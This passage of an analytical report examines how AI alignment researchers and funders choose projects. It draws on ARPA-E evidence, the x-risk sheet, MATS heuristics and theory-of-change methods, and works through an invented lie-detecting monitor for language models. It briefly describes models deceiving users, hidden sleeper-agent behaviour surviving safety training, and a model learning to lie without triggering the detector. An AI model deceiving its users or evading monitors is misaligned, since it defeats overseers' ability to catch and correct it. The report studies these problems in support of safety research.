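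Most of the evidence on ARPA-E's choices comes from one small group of researchers, so this verdict does not independently confirm the studies above. Azoulay and colleagues disclose that two of them sat on the committee and that the other two, Goldstein and Kearney, were its consultants and analysed the data. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. These connections do not make the findings wrong.

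The National Academies' second review, published in August 2026, found that companies with ARPA-E awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). Grist reports that $4 billion of ARPA-E money had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding. About 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to copy a technology once a start-up had shown that it could work. These effects are larger than those visible in 2017, but comparing winners with rejected applicants still doesn't separate the benefit of an award from the managers' skill in choosing projects.

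Congress ordered this review, and ARPA-E paid for it. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in technologies like those ARPA-E supports, and the other oversaw staff with current ARPA-E funding.

The review's findings about staff may matter more for project selection. ARPA-E's hiring has shifted towards people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and most managers have never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended performance measures that reward managers for taking risks. If the results of giving managers discretion depend on who the managers are, the results from 2009 to 2015 may not hold today. The agency has also begun testing quicker funding decisions for exploratory research outside its established programmes (Patel, 2026, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery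 of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*).

### Why rare breakthroughs are hard to measure

ARPA-E's managers took risks in the hope of a few enormous successes, which early measures are bad at detecting. A project that leads to a new industry and one that leads to a single unused patent both count as "at least one patent application". Goldstein and Kearney expect the agency's effect on the energy system to take decades, but the oldest projects in their data had begun only six years before the study period ended.

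The National Academies committee thought that promoted projects might eventually match the others on average but vary more, with more big successes and more complete failures. A comparison of averages would miss this difference. For an agency that can tolerate many failures, the big successes would be the main reason to prefer discretion.

Danielson proposed judging ARPA-E by the billion-dollar companies it had funded. In 2020 he counted three, worth $8.5 billion together, or about 2.5 times the agency's total spending. But Ginkgo Bioworks alone accounted for $4.2 billion, and without it the ratio falls to about 1.3. The companies' value also reflects other people's money and work, and it belongs to their owners rather than to taxpayers.

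Breakthroughs may be too rare to compare two selection methods, even once every project's result is known. Suppose that one in 100 projects chosen by score leads to a breakthrough, compared with two in 100 chosen by managers. A funder that backs 80 projects of each kind can expect 0.8 breakthroughs from the score group and 1.6 from the managers' group. Yet about 43% of the time, the managers' group would, by chance, produce no more breakthroughs than the score group.

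Whether a project looks successful also depends on when it is assessed. Natron Energy, which made sodium-ion batteries, won $19.9 million from ARPA-E in 2020 to expand its technology and announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024. Grist reports that the company closed in 2025 after failing to find investors for the factory. Fervo, a geothermal company that had ARPA-E support as early as 2019, did not go public until 2026. A review in 2024 would probably have overrated Natron and underrated Fervo.

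An alignment funder with a few dozen projects would have even less evidence to judge by. It could still collect some of the evidence ARPA-E lacks by funding a few high-scoring proposals that its experts would have rejected and comparing their early results with those of the projects the experts chose.

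## What questions do alignment researchers put to their own projects?

Alignment researchers have written their own question sets, usually to check a plan privately or to explain a finished paper. These sets often cover the harm a project might do and whether someone else would do the work anyway, which the Heilmeier Catechism leaves out. Most have less than the Catechism does about cost and "exams," its term for checks on a project's success.

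### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the most detailed of these sets, a 15-question form called the x-risk sheet. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Researchers answer seven questions in writing. The other eight are checkboxes, and a tick is a warning sign, though Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer decides whether a project helps.

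The first eight questions are about the project's long-term impact.

1. *Overview.* How will the work reduce x-risk? Researchers sketch the argument, preferably with likely objections and what would change their minds.
2. *Direct effects.* Which hazards or failures does it reduce? Examples include AI systems that deceive people or seek power.
3. *Diffuse effects.* Which contributing factors does it improve? These include monitoring tools, the cost of safety features and an organisation's attitude to safety.
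4. *What's at stake.* In what future scenario could this research prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life? The answer separates work that might prevent a catastrophe from work that is merely useful.
5. *Result fragility.* Researchers tick this box if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, depend heavily on the exact settings, or come only from tasks and models well behind the leading edge. Plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so an untested one is worth little.
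6. *Problem difficulty.* A tick means that no practical system could ever do the task much better than humans.
7. *Human unreliability.* A tick means that the method depends on hand-made rules, expert supervision or people not making mistakes.
8. *Competitive pressures.* A tick means that the method makes AI systems less capable or less profitable, so companies may not adopt it unless regulators force them to.

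The sixth question screens out research that human-level AI would make redundant. If humans are already close to the best possible performance at a task, an AI system with human-level ability will match whatever the research achieves. Finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a neural network, passes this test. People cannot find them unaided even in today's networks, so the ability will not arrive automatically with human-level AI.

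The third question reflects Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument that failures in complex systems rarely have one root cause. They argue that tracing a disaster back to a single cause misses factors such as rushed schedules and weak safety teams. A funder who insisted on a direct link between each project and a prevented disaster would therefore reject some useful work. The drawback of counting indirect effects is that almost any project can claim some.

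### Capabilities externalities

The next six questions are about capabilities externalities, the extent to which safety work also makes AI systems more capable in general. Researchers explain in writing why their work improves safety more than capabilities, then name one way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring x-risks closer. They tick the remaining boxes if the work:

- advances tasks that people usually count as capabilities research;
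- helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency;
- improves a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in humans;
- makes AI safer along with, or by means of, other advances in AI.

The fifteenth question leaves room for anything else.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to show that their methods improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They suggest measuring each method's effect on both a safety score and a general one, such as accuracy at recognising images. If a model's score on a safety test improves and nothing else about it changes, it has probably become safer. If it has also become much better at planning, the overall effect is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

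Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by being more honest about what it knows, or by becoming better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration, because knowing more facts is an ordinary gain in capability that companies pursue anyway.

Later work supports measuring the effect rather than guessing it. *Safetywashing* (2024) urges researchers who create safety benchmarks to report how strongly the scores correlate with general capabilities. This correlation varies between measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the average correlation among models from the same organisation was −0.14 for a misalignment measure and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

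The tick-boxes are harder to defend. The list of general goals includes carrying out clear instructions and being helpful, so a project that taught a model to do what its users intend would get a tick, even though that is a central aim of alignment research. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this, arguing that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences is partly training for intelligence. They would rather researchers taught models lasting human values.

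Two parts of the sheet are also in tension. A method that makes a model less capable gets a tick for competitive pressures, and one that makes it more capable gets a tick for externalities, so only methods with almost no effect on capabilities pass both. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls the extra complexity and lost capability that come with a safety method a "safety tax", and expects developers to adopt methods more readily when the tax is low. They would presumably adopt a method even more readily if it made their models slightly better, so a funder that strictly avoided externalities could reject the safety methods that companies are most likely to use. A small gain in capability that companies would soon have made anyway seems acceptable in exchange for a safety method that they actually adopt.

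Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for others to build those systems. This is persuasive for a small research group, because it loses little by not advancing capabilities and the systems will arrive regardless.

### How papers have used the sheet

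Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five published papers, including two of their own. One was Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. They disclosed under possible harms that the team had contributed to capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster, but they judged the contribution too small for a tick. Another paper was on adversarial training, which trains models on deliberately misleading inputs to make them harder to fool. They ticked the competitive-pressures box for this paper because the method made models less accurate and much more expensive to train.

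All five papers were finished, so the answers could not change what the researchers did. The sheet could help with project selection only if a researcher filled it in before starting, when the questions about results have no answers yet.

A few papers have included the sheet since. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) and *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, came from teams that included Hendrycks and Mazeika. Hou and Green (2023), who were not part of their group, also used it in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. Later examples are hard to find, and the sheet does not seem to have become a normal part of safety papers. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* did give some researchers a financial reason to write this kind of analysis, by offering $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained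 how they related to x-risk.

The answers in these papers show how easily a researcher can satisfy the written questions. The forecasting paper argues that AI forecasts could improve decisions, that better decisions would make conflict less likely, and that less conflict would slow the development of AI weapons. Each step is possible, but a paper on crop yields could make a similar argument. Hou and Green propose that values should agree at four levels, from the individual to the whole world. They state that their paper directly addresses x-risk because it clarifies what any real solution would require, then describe its main effect as diffuse, and both statements would be hard to disprove.

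Written answers still have one advantage over a researcher's informal assurances because every reader sees the same answers. A critic can point to the weakest step, and the researcher cannot quietly give the next funder a different justification. This only helps if somebody reads and challenges the answers. Otherwise, the sheet would probably turn into paperwork that people complete just before a deadline.

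### Shorter lists by trainees

New researchers often need something quicker than a 15-part form. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023) gives the questions that Dane Sherburn used to compare projects after training at SERI MATS, a programme, now called MATS, that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In brief, they are:

- *Impact.* Is there a believable story in which the project reduces x-risk?
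- *Clarity.* Can the researcher explain the main question in a few sentences?
- *Relevance.* Could any likely result change the researcher's mind?
- *Mentorship.* Can a mentor give useful guidance?
- *Feedback.* Will the first signs of progress come within a day or a week, or only after months?
- *Efficiency.* Is there a faster way to run the experiments, such as using an existing model instead of training one?
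- *Resources.* Does the project need data, computing power or money, and how long will it take to get them?
- *Excitement.* Does the researcher want to do it?
- *Timespan.* Does it fit the time available?
- *Downsides.* Does it have capabilities externalities, or could it increase x-risk?
- *Leaveability.* How easy would it be to drop?

These questions are useful to someone choosing what to work on next month. The question about relevance may be the most valuable, because it can rule out a project before any work begins. If a researcher is 95% sure how an experiment will turn out, and the unlikely result wouldn't change anyone's plans, there is little reason to run it.

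The impact question is much harder to answer. Sherburn also suggested estimating a project's impact in "microdooms", where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe. A reader doubted that one person's project could achieve that much and suggested "nanodooms", each a thousandth as large. The reader cited an estimate that reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth up to $100 million, or $1 million per microdoom. At that rate, a $50,000 project would have to avert 50 nanodooms to be worth its cost. Nobody can estimate the effect of a small project that precisely, so the number adds little to the believable story.

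In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe how they chose projects as trainees at SERI MATS. They practised back-chaining, or reasoning back from the problem to a project. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows down to everything that makes it hard, and repeated this for each of those problems. Many branches ended at the lack of a precise definition for a concept such as agency, so they decided to look for a general method of finding such definitions.

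Their mentor called this the best idea he had heard yet, but they dropped it after more reading and a conversation with another researcher. Next they tried to develop a better version of information theory. They abandoned that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment and they had none. They then settled on studying how a language model's weights change when developers use rewards to train it to act more like an agent.

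The trainees could have found the second project's weakness by asking for a believable story about its impact, but they didn't see it until somebody else asked. Afterwards they wrote 12 heuristics, including "Know what success looks like" and a preference for neglected work. They also concluded that beginners should identify several important problems and work on whichever one they have a good idea for, rather than search for the single most important one.

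More recent guidance from training programmes leaves much of the questioning to mentors. Fellows in MATS's 2026 programme have 12 weeks, and most settle the scope of their project with a mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*. In the past, the first milestone has been a project proposal or research plan. One mentor in MATS's *Founding and Field Building* promises to "pressure-test" a project's "theory of change", meaning the chain of steps from the project to its intended effect, and aims to agree on a concrete project within two weeks. Other MATS mentors propose several projects or assign one. SPAR, a part-time programme that also matches newcomers with mentors, advises applicants who describe an experiment to explain its rationale, the data they expect and how the findings would advance AI safety.

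This arrangement fits the trainees' experience, since a mentor can keep asking until the answer makes sense. It also depends on the mentor's judgement, and the trainees' mentor had favoured a project that they soon dropped.

The table compares the main written sets with the Catechism.

| Topic | Catechism | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Sherburn's heuristics | Garrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
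| Difference success would make | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits of current practice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost of the research | Yes | No | Yes, as resources | No |
| Duration | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Test of success, named in advance | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Speed of feedback | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm the work might do | Not directly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether it would happen anyway | No | Partly | No | Yes, as neglectedness |

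The most important omission is exams, meaning checks on whether a project is succeeding. Sherburn asks how easy it would be to leave a project, but a researcher also needs to know what result should make them stop.

### Eight answers for a deception detector

The following example shows how the Catechism's questions can change a plan. The project and all its figures are invented. Two researchers want to build a detector that looks for signs that a language model is deceiving its user. The detector would read the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

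1. *What are you trying to do?* The vague answer is "detect deception in AI". A better one is "raise an alarm when a model tells a user something that it knows is false". The team now has to establish what the model knows, perhaps by asking it the same question in a setting where it has no reason to lie. Honest mistakes go into the data as examples that should not trigger the alarm.
2. *How do people do it today, and what are the limits?* "Current methods are unreliable" changes nothing. A specific answer is that people use a second model to read what the first one writes, which fails when the text gives no hint of the lie. The team therefore adds a text-only monitor for comparison, because its detector is useful only if it catches lies that the monitor misses.
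3. *What is new, and why should it work?* Instead of "we use the latest techniques", the team proposes to study lies that a model tells to reach a goal, rather than lies that researchers ordered it to tell. It has no evidence yet that the two look alike inside the network, so it schedules a small pilot for the first two weeks.
4. *Who cares?* "Deception is a serious risk" is true of every project in the area. The team names the staff at an AI company who decide which conversations a person should review. Those staff explain that they can't read thousands of false alarms, which gives the team a much stricter target.
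5. *What are the risks?* "It may not generalise" fits almost any detector. The likeliest failure here is that the detector learns to recognise fiction or talk about lying. The team adds stories and role-play in which a model makes false statements without deceiving anyone.
6. *How much will it cost?* The first guess is $200,000. An itemised budget has $120,000 for salaries, $20,000 for computing and $30,000 for people to check 3,000 conversations at $10 each, or $170,000 in all. Since checking costs more than computing, the team starts with 300 conversations and orders the rest only if the labels prove consistent.
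7. *How long will it take?* "Six months" becomes two weeks for the pilot, ten weeks to build the scenarios and three months for harder tests. The team reserves the last month for testing a model that did not exist at the start.
8. *What are the exams?* "Better accuracy" sets no level that the detector must reach. At three months, the detector must catch half of the lies that the text-only monitor misses, in kinds of scenario that were absent from its training, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest answers. Otherwise the team stops and publishes what went wrong. In the final exam, outsiders write the scenarios and the limit is one false alarm per 10,000.

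The stricter limit is needed when deceptive answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers. In a million answers, it will catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. If it also flags 1% of honest answers, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. If it flags only one honest answer in 10,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms will be real.

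That target also affects how much data the team needs. If the team runs the detector on 30,000 honest answers and gets no false alarms, it can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. If it tests 1,000 honest answers and gets no false alarms, a rate as high as three in 1,000 is still plausible.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, and argues that the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score. Even if the detector's average score is good, the team should therefore publish every lie it missed in the final exam and let the outsiders keep trying to get lies past it.

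In an essay on research areas, Hendrycks and a co-author note that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which might help someone make the model more capable. They also list common criticisms of honesty research, including that the tools are fragile, that researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations, and that future models may learn to evade detection. They rated the area as highly neglected but expected more researchers to enter it soon, so the team needs to check whether others are now building the same detector.

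With the vague answers, the pair would probably have trained a detector on lies produced on request and reported its accuracy on more lies of that kind. The specific answers lead to a different experiment, and most of the changes take little effort because they are made before the work starts.

### Perez's case for experimenting first

Some researchers think it is better to run a few experiments before answering questions like these. In a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez said he sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. At other times he forward-chains, which means he follows up early results that look promising and works out, during the project or afterwards, what problem they might help with.

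An early test may take Perez a day, a couple of hours or just a few messages to a model. He gave the example of situational awareness, which includes whether a model can tell that it is being tested. He knew that people considered the topic important, but he had not ranked it against others or spent half a day reading about it. He woke up with an idea for a question to ask a model, tried it, and found the response interesting enough to pursue.

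Perez then writes up the day's experiments with a short motivation and asks colleagues for comments, which help him decide whether to continue. He thinks this leads to a better conversation, because a project's value often depends on details that are hard to discuss in the abstract. So he considers why the work matters after he has some results, but before he commits much time to it.

One critic commenting on the published interview thought this was a poor way to choose projects. The critic summarised it as working forward from "what seems quick and easy" while paying attention to what other people talk about. The critic argued that this method would reliably produce publications but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would probably have done something similar and the results would not change how people think or build things.

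In reply, Perez suggested that they disagreed about what alignment research lacks. Pursuing what everyone already discusses adds little if the field lacks good ideas, but if it has promising agendas and too few people working on them, a researcher who works quickly and well can contribute a lot, perhaps even doubling the good work on one agenda. He said that people who find the existing agendas unpromising should not use his approach. He also supports back-chaining, and used it for the sleeper agents project, in which he and his colleagues found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

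The critic's summary leaves out several limits that Perez set in the interview. Perez said that forward-chaining works best when a new technology has left many easy questions unexplored, as happened around GPT-3 and happens again with each new generation of models. He considered it less suitable for conceptual work, for areas where others have already answered the easy questions, and for junior researchers without a mentor. He also thought that urgent safety problems called for more top-down planning.

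The critic has a strong point about new models, however. Easy findings are most plentiful right after a release, but that is also when the most people are looking for them. If another team would have published the same finding three months later, the first team's main contribution is to make it available three months sooner. That may matter if a company is about to release a dangerous model, but a finding that nobody else was likely to make usually matters more.

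The critic's argument is weaker in less popular areas. The average line of technical safety work has fewer than ten full-time researchers, so many reasonable experiments may go undone for years even though everybody agrees they would be useful. Perez recommends talking for 30 minutes with any group that seems to be doing the same thing, and has found that the group's angle is almost always somewhat different. If the group has already made progress on exactly the same problem, he would join it or work on something else.

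*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems as alignment researchers on ten known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It warns that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Human researchers now add less by quickly running obvious experiments on well-defined problems, and more by finding problems that nobody has defined. This favours the critic, but the same tools also make a one-day pilot even easier to run, so it makes even less sense to spend weeks debating a question that a quick experiment could answer.

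Perez is therefore right to start an empirical project with a day or two of experiments, provided that they need few resources, are safe, and could change the plan. For the deception detector, a pilot would reveal more about whether deliberate lies are visible in the activations than any written answer could. But a promising early result doesn't show that the work matters or that nobody else will do it, so the critic is right that researchers should answer those questions before they commit the next six months to the full project. Back-chaining has to come first when even the first experiment needs a lot of resources, or when the hard part is deciding what to measure.

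## What does writing a theory of change test?

A researcher with promising early results still has to explain how they could make AI systems safer. One way is to write a theory of change, which sets out the steps and assumptions that connect the project's activities to the result the researcher wants in the world. Writing one tests whether the researcher can describe every step, but finding out whether those steps would lead to the result takes evidence about each one. The method began as a way of collecting that evidence, but alignment training programmes have adopted the writing more than the evidence collection.

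### Origins in programme evaluation

According to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, people who evaluate social programmes had long used "logframes", charts that connect a programme's inputs, activities and outputs to its long-term goal. These charts were less useful for large community programmes, because often nobody had clearly stated what a programme was meant to do or how.

Carol Weiss popularised the term "theory of change" in 1995. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, she proposed that evaluators write down every assumption behind a programme and then gather data on each one to find out which break down and where.

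Weiss's example was a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, which she divided into 15 small steps. Young people must hear about the training, sign up, attend regularly and learn the skills. Jobs must also exist, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. The larger assumption is that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good work habits. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, excellent teaching will not help much. Weiss reported that even the best such programmes raised employment by only perhaps 5 to 10%.

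An evaluator who counted only how many participants found jobs would see a small effect and not know why. Data on each step can show whether few people attended the programme or whether it taught its lessons well and still got nobody hired. *Strengthening theories of change in women's group interventions to improve learning* distinguishes "implementation failure", where staff did not deliver the programme as planned, from "theory failure", where the idea itself was wrong. Better management may fix an implementation failure but not a theory failure.

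Weiss also noticed that spelling out a programme's assumptions helped staff before any data were collected. Staff usually worked from intuition, and colleagues could hold conflicting theories without knowing it. Some programme developers told her that the exercise was as valuable as the evaluation itself.

### A chain with five links

To build a theory of change, a researcher names the final result and works backwards through the conditions needed to reach it. For each link in this chain, the researcher states the assumption behind it and chooses a sign that would show it failing. *Theory of Change*, a paper on complex health programmes, likewise recommends measuring an indicator for every expected step.

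In the invented deception detector example, suppose a university team has found a pattern in a small model's activations that appears when the model lies. The team wants a developer to fix or withdraw a model because the detector caught it deceiving users. For that to happen, the developer must install the detector, and its staff must act on the alarms. The developer will install it only if it catches lies that the developer's other monitors miss. The detector must also work on the developer's own models, and the original finding must be real.

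| Link | Assumption | Sign that the link is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The finding is real | The pattern reflects lying, rather than a quirk of the test questions | Another team writes new scenarios and the pattern disappears |
| 2. It holds in the developer's models | Larger models process lies in a similar way | Detection gets worse with each larger model in the same family |
| 3. The detector adds something | Some lies leave no trace in the text | A text-only monitor catches nearly all the same lies |
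| 4. The developer installs it | The benefit justifies the computing and engineering time | No developer's safety team will agree to a trial |
| 5. Staff act on the alarms | Somebody has time to investigate and authority to hold back a model | Staff stop reading the alarms within a month |

An academic paper would normally cover the first link and perhaps the next two. The team could publish the paper and win praise for it without ever finding out that no developer wanted the detector.

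The team can test the links in any order, and the fourth is one of the cheapest to check. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no developer would ever install such a detector, and that a few conversations with developers would reveal this. Having those conversations before spending the $170,000 budget would save an expected $51,000. Real conversations are less reliable, since people are often polite about ideas they will never use, but talking to developers costs almost nothing.

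### What the probabilities can and can't tell you

If each of the five links has a 0.7 probability of holding, given that all the earlier ones have held, the probability that the whole chain holds is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A team that is fairly confident in every step should therefore expect the chain to fail about five times in six.

The words "given that all the earlier ones have held" are essential because a developer that has installed a detector is more likely to read its alarms than a developer picked at random. If 0.7 is the probability of each link on its own, multiplying the figures may give the wrong answer. The probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, depending on how the links are related.

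A project may also have more than one route to the same result. Outside evaluators could use the detector to test models before release. That route needs the same first two links, plus three of its own: the evaluators adopt the detector, the developer gives them access to the activations, and the developer fixes or withdraws a model that fails. If each of these also has a probability of 0.7, the calculation is:

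- Both shared links hold: 0.7² = 0.49.
- One route's remaining three links hold: 0.7³ ≈ 0.34.
- At least one of the two routes works, once the shared links hold: 1 − (1 − 0.343)² ≈ 0.57.
- The project reaches its result: 0.49 × 0.57 ≈ 0.28.

Treating the two routes as completely independent would give 0.31, which is too high because a false finding would make both fail. Even 0.28 is probably optimistic, because a developer that refuses to install the detector may also refuse to give evaluators access. The more often the routes fail together, the closer the figure gets to 0.17.

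The shared links deserve the most attention. If better experiments raise the probability that the finding is real from 0.7 to 0.9, the total rises from 0.28 to 0.36. The same improvement to a link that only one route uses raises the total to only 0.31. Adding more routes can't raise the total above 0.49 unless the shared links become stronger.

These comparisons are useful, but the totals depend on guessed probabilities. The original chain has a probability of 0.08 if every link is assigned 0.6 and 0.33 if every link is assigned 0.8. That is a fourfold difference, and few people could defend choosing 0.7 over either value.

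The number of links also depends partly on how finely the team chooses to divide the argument. If it splits each link in two and keeps writing 0.7, the overall probability falls from 0.17 to 0.03, although the project hasn't changed. To keep the same result, it would have to give each of the ten smaller links about 0.84. A careful applicant who lists ten steps can therefore look much worse than a careless one who lists three. The probability also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, so a small chance of preventing a disaster may be worth more than a near-certain small improvement.

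Rough probabilities are a reasonable way to decide which link of a single project to test first, but a poor way to rank projects written up by different people.

### How alignment programmes teach it

MATS, the mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, has published detailed instructions. For MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), trainees wrote about two to five pages, which the programme expected to take five to eight hours. They had to describe a way in which advanced AI could cause harm, a theory of change for reducing that risk, the main ways the project might fail, and why they had chosen it. The marking scheme had 100 points:

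- *Threat model, 20 points.* Does the plan explain how much the work could affect the risk, whether that is feasible, and how neglected the approach is?
- *Theory of change, 40 points.* Does the mechanism seem reasonable? Does the plan state its key assumptions, and cover possible failures and misuse?
- *Activities and outputs, 40 points.* Are they specific, achievable and dated, and will they provide enough information to judge the project's success?

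This covers most of Weiss's method, but trainees did not have to say how they would tell if each link was failing. A plan could earn full marks for its assumptions without anyone checking them.

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how MATS used an earlier version in winter 2023–24. Ten former trainees graded the plans, and the median score was 76. MATS considered these grades, mentors' endorsements and outside funding when deciding who could stay for an extension. On average, trainees thought they had improved by 1.25 points out of 10 at building theories of change, the smallest gain among four research skills. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises MATS's alumni survey for having no comparison group, which these self-ratings also lack.

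The winter programme also included a workshop with Michael Aird, whose slides, *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, are on the 2024 reading list. Aird warns that accurate, clearly written research can still be useless if it affects no important decision or never reaches the people who make one. In his main example, a researcher asks funders and policy staff what they most need to know about nuclear risk before settling on a question. They want to know how best to prevent huge increases in nuclear arsenals, so the researcher studies that and sends them the conclusions directly.

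AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams work on a project for three months, lists theory of change first among its four criteria for choosing projects. Applicants for the 2026 programme had to explain how success would make the world safer. The organisers gave feedback on the first version of each proposal, then judged a revised one. In their template, they also suggest stating the theory's assumptions about advanced AI and human society, and a backup plan.

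One accepted project compares ways for governments to ration computing power, such as auctioning permits. According to its summary, published by AI Safety Camp, better mechanisms will make such controls easier to enforce and so reduce the pressure to build unsafe systems. The planned outputs include recommendations and a checklist for regulators. The summary doesn't mention that a government must first decide to ration computing power and then choose the recommended design, which may well be the weakest link in the plan. According to a fundraising page for AI Safety Camp, the organisers plan to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously.

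MATS has also used the term for something different. Its application for summer 2026 included a "theory of change" score from 0 to 100, which measured how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores were shortlisted by at least one mentor or mentoring team, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The score tests agreement with the programme's view of the risks, though it may still be a convenient filter. An applicant could match the reference ranking perfectly without knowing how any project would reduce those risks.

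### Do better theories go with better projects?

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the scores for trainees' research plans (abbreviated as SRP and FRP) with the trainees' later performance in three cohorts. It uses rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the plan scores put trainees in exactly the same order as the other measure, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations with mentors' ratings were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The correlations with publications after the programme ranged from −0.04 to 0.08.

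With 72 to 98 trainees per cohort, each correlation with mentors' ratings has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the apparent decline could be chance. The figures do show that a plan's score was a poor guide to how well a mentor would rate the trainee or whether the trainee would publish.

That result does not settle how useful theories of change are, because the scores covered the whole plan and the marking scheme changed between cohorts. The outcomes were also the wrong ones for testing this. A mentor may give a high rating to a fast and skilful researcher whose project will never affect an AI company, and MATS (2026) found that mentors' separate ratings mostly reflected a single overall impression. MATS concluded that the plans were still worth keeping because they make trainees think, but that it should not substitute the scores for mentors' judgement.

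Other fields have used the method for longer, but their reviews contain little evidence about results. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012) drew on 40 interviews with staff from 25 organisations. It found that the method can help people design more realistic programmes and works best when organisations keep it flexible. These are users' opinions, so they can't show whether the same programmes would have done worse without it.

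*Theory based evaluation in practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) comes closer to showing an effect on decisions. It examines six published evaluations built around a programme's theory. In at least one, the evaluators identified unnecessary parts of a programme, which a manager could then cut. Other evaluations raised new questions or showed why a successful pilot was hard to expand. But the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory, and six published cases may not be typical.

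Many written theories are also not good enough to test. *Theories of change for e-health interventions targeting HIV/STIs and sexual risk* reviewed online health programmes and found that the reports often lacked clear pathways from activities to results, so the reviewers had to infer some links. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, complained that evaluators often used programme theory simplistically. *Combining the theory of change and realist evaluation approaches*, which applied the method to a South African mobile health service, lists among the method's weaknesses that it takes a lot of time and tends to produce a linear account with little detail about causes.

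A theory of change drawn as a straight line would seriously oversimplify the case of the deception detector. If a developer trains a model until the detector's alarms stop, the model may have learned to lie without triggering them. Installing the detector would then weaken the finding that the whole chain depends on.

None of this shows that projects with a written theory of change achieve more than similar projects without one. The best case for the exercise in alignment is that it takes only five to eight hours of a three-month project, and finding one faulty step in the theory early could save the remaining time.

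### Justifying a choice already made

A fair objection is that a researcher may choose a project because it is interesting or fashionable and write the theory of change afterwards. In winter 2023–24, MATS trainees submitted their plans halfway through the research phase, when most had presumably been working on their projects for weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* still describes a midway deadline for the plan as traditional. A trainee who is already halfway through a project has a strong reason to find it worthwhile.

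Seeking funding adds to the problem. Stein and Valters, in *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in international development*, list the need to "sell" a theory to a funder among the method's difficulties. MATS modelled its 2024 plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to alignment researchers, and wanted trainees to learn to explain their work in a way that appeals to funders. That skill is useful, but writing for funders rewards people for making a weak link sound strong.

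A plausible chain is also easy to produce. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide on the MATS reading list, suggests practising by writing several theories for the same project, each leading to a different kind of impact. If one project can support several theories, having one is weak evidence that the project is a good choice.

Defenders can reply that a chain written afterwards still gives critics something specific to attack, as an answer on the x-risk sheet does. This works best when researchers feel free to admit doubts. Critics at the London School of Economics want organisations to use theories of change for learning rather than accountability. *Theories of Change* (2015), from the development think tank ODI, recommends treating them as a compass rather than a map.

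If researchers can revise a theory of change at any time, no result can show that it was wrong. To prevent this, they can keep dated copies and write down what would count as failure before the results come in. They can still change their plan, but everyone can see that they did and why. They can also write a theory of change for the best project they rejected. If it is just as convincing as the one for the project they chose, they chose between the projects for some other reason.

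### Benefits that nobody foresaw

Basic research is harder to judge by its theory of change, because its main benefits may come by routes that nobody could have predicted. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages between computers. If a programme requires a convincing theory of change, it may favour monitoring tools over agent foundations simply because a monitoring tool has an obvious user.

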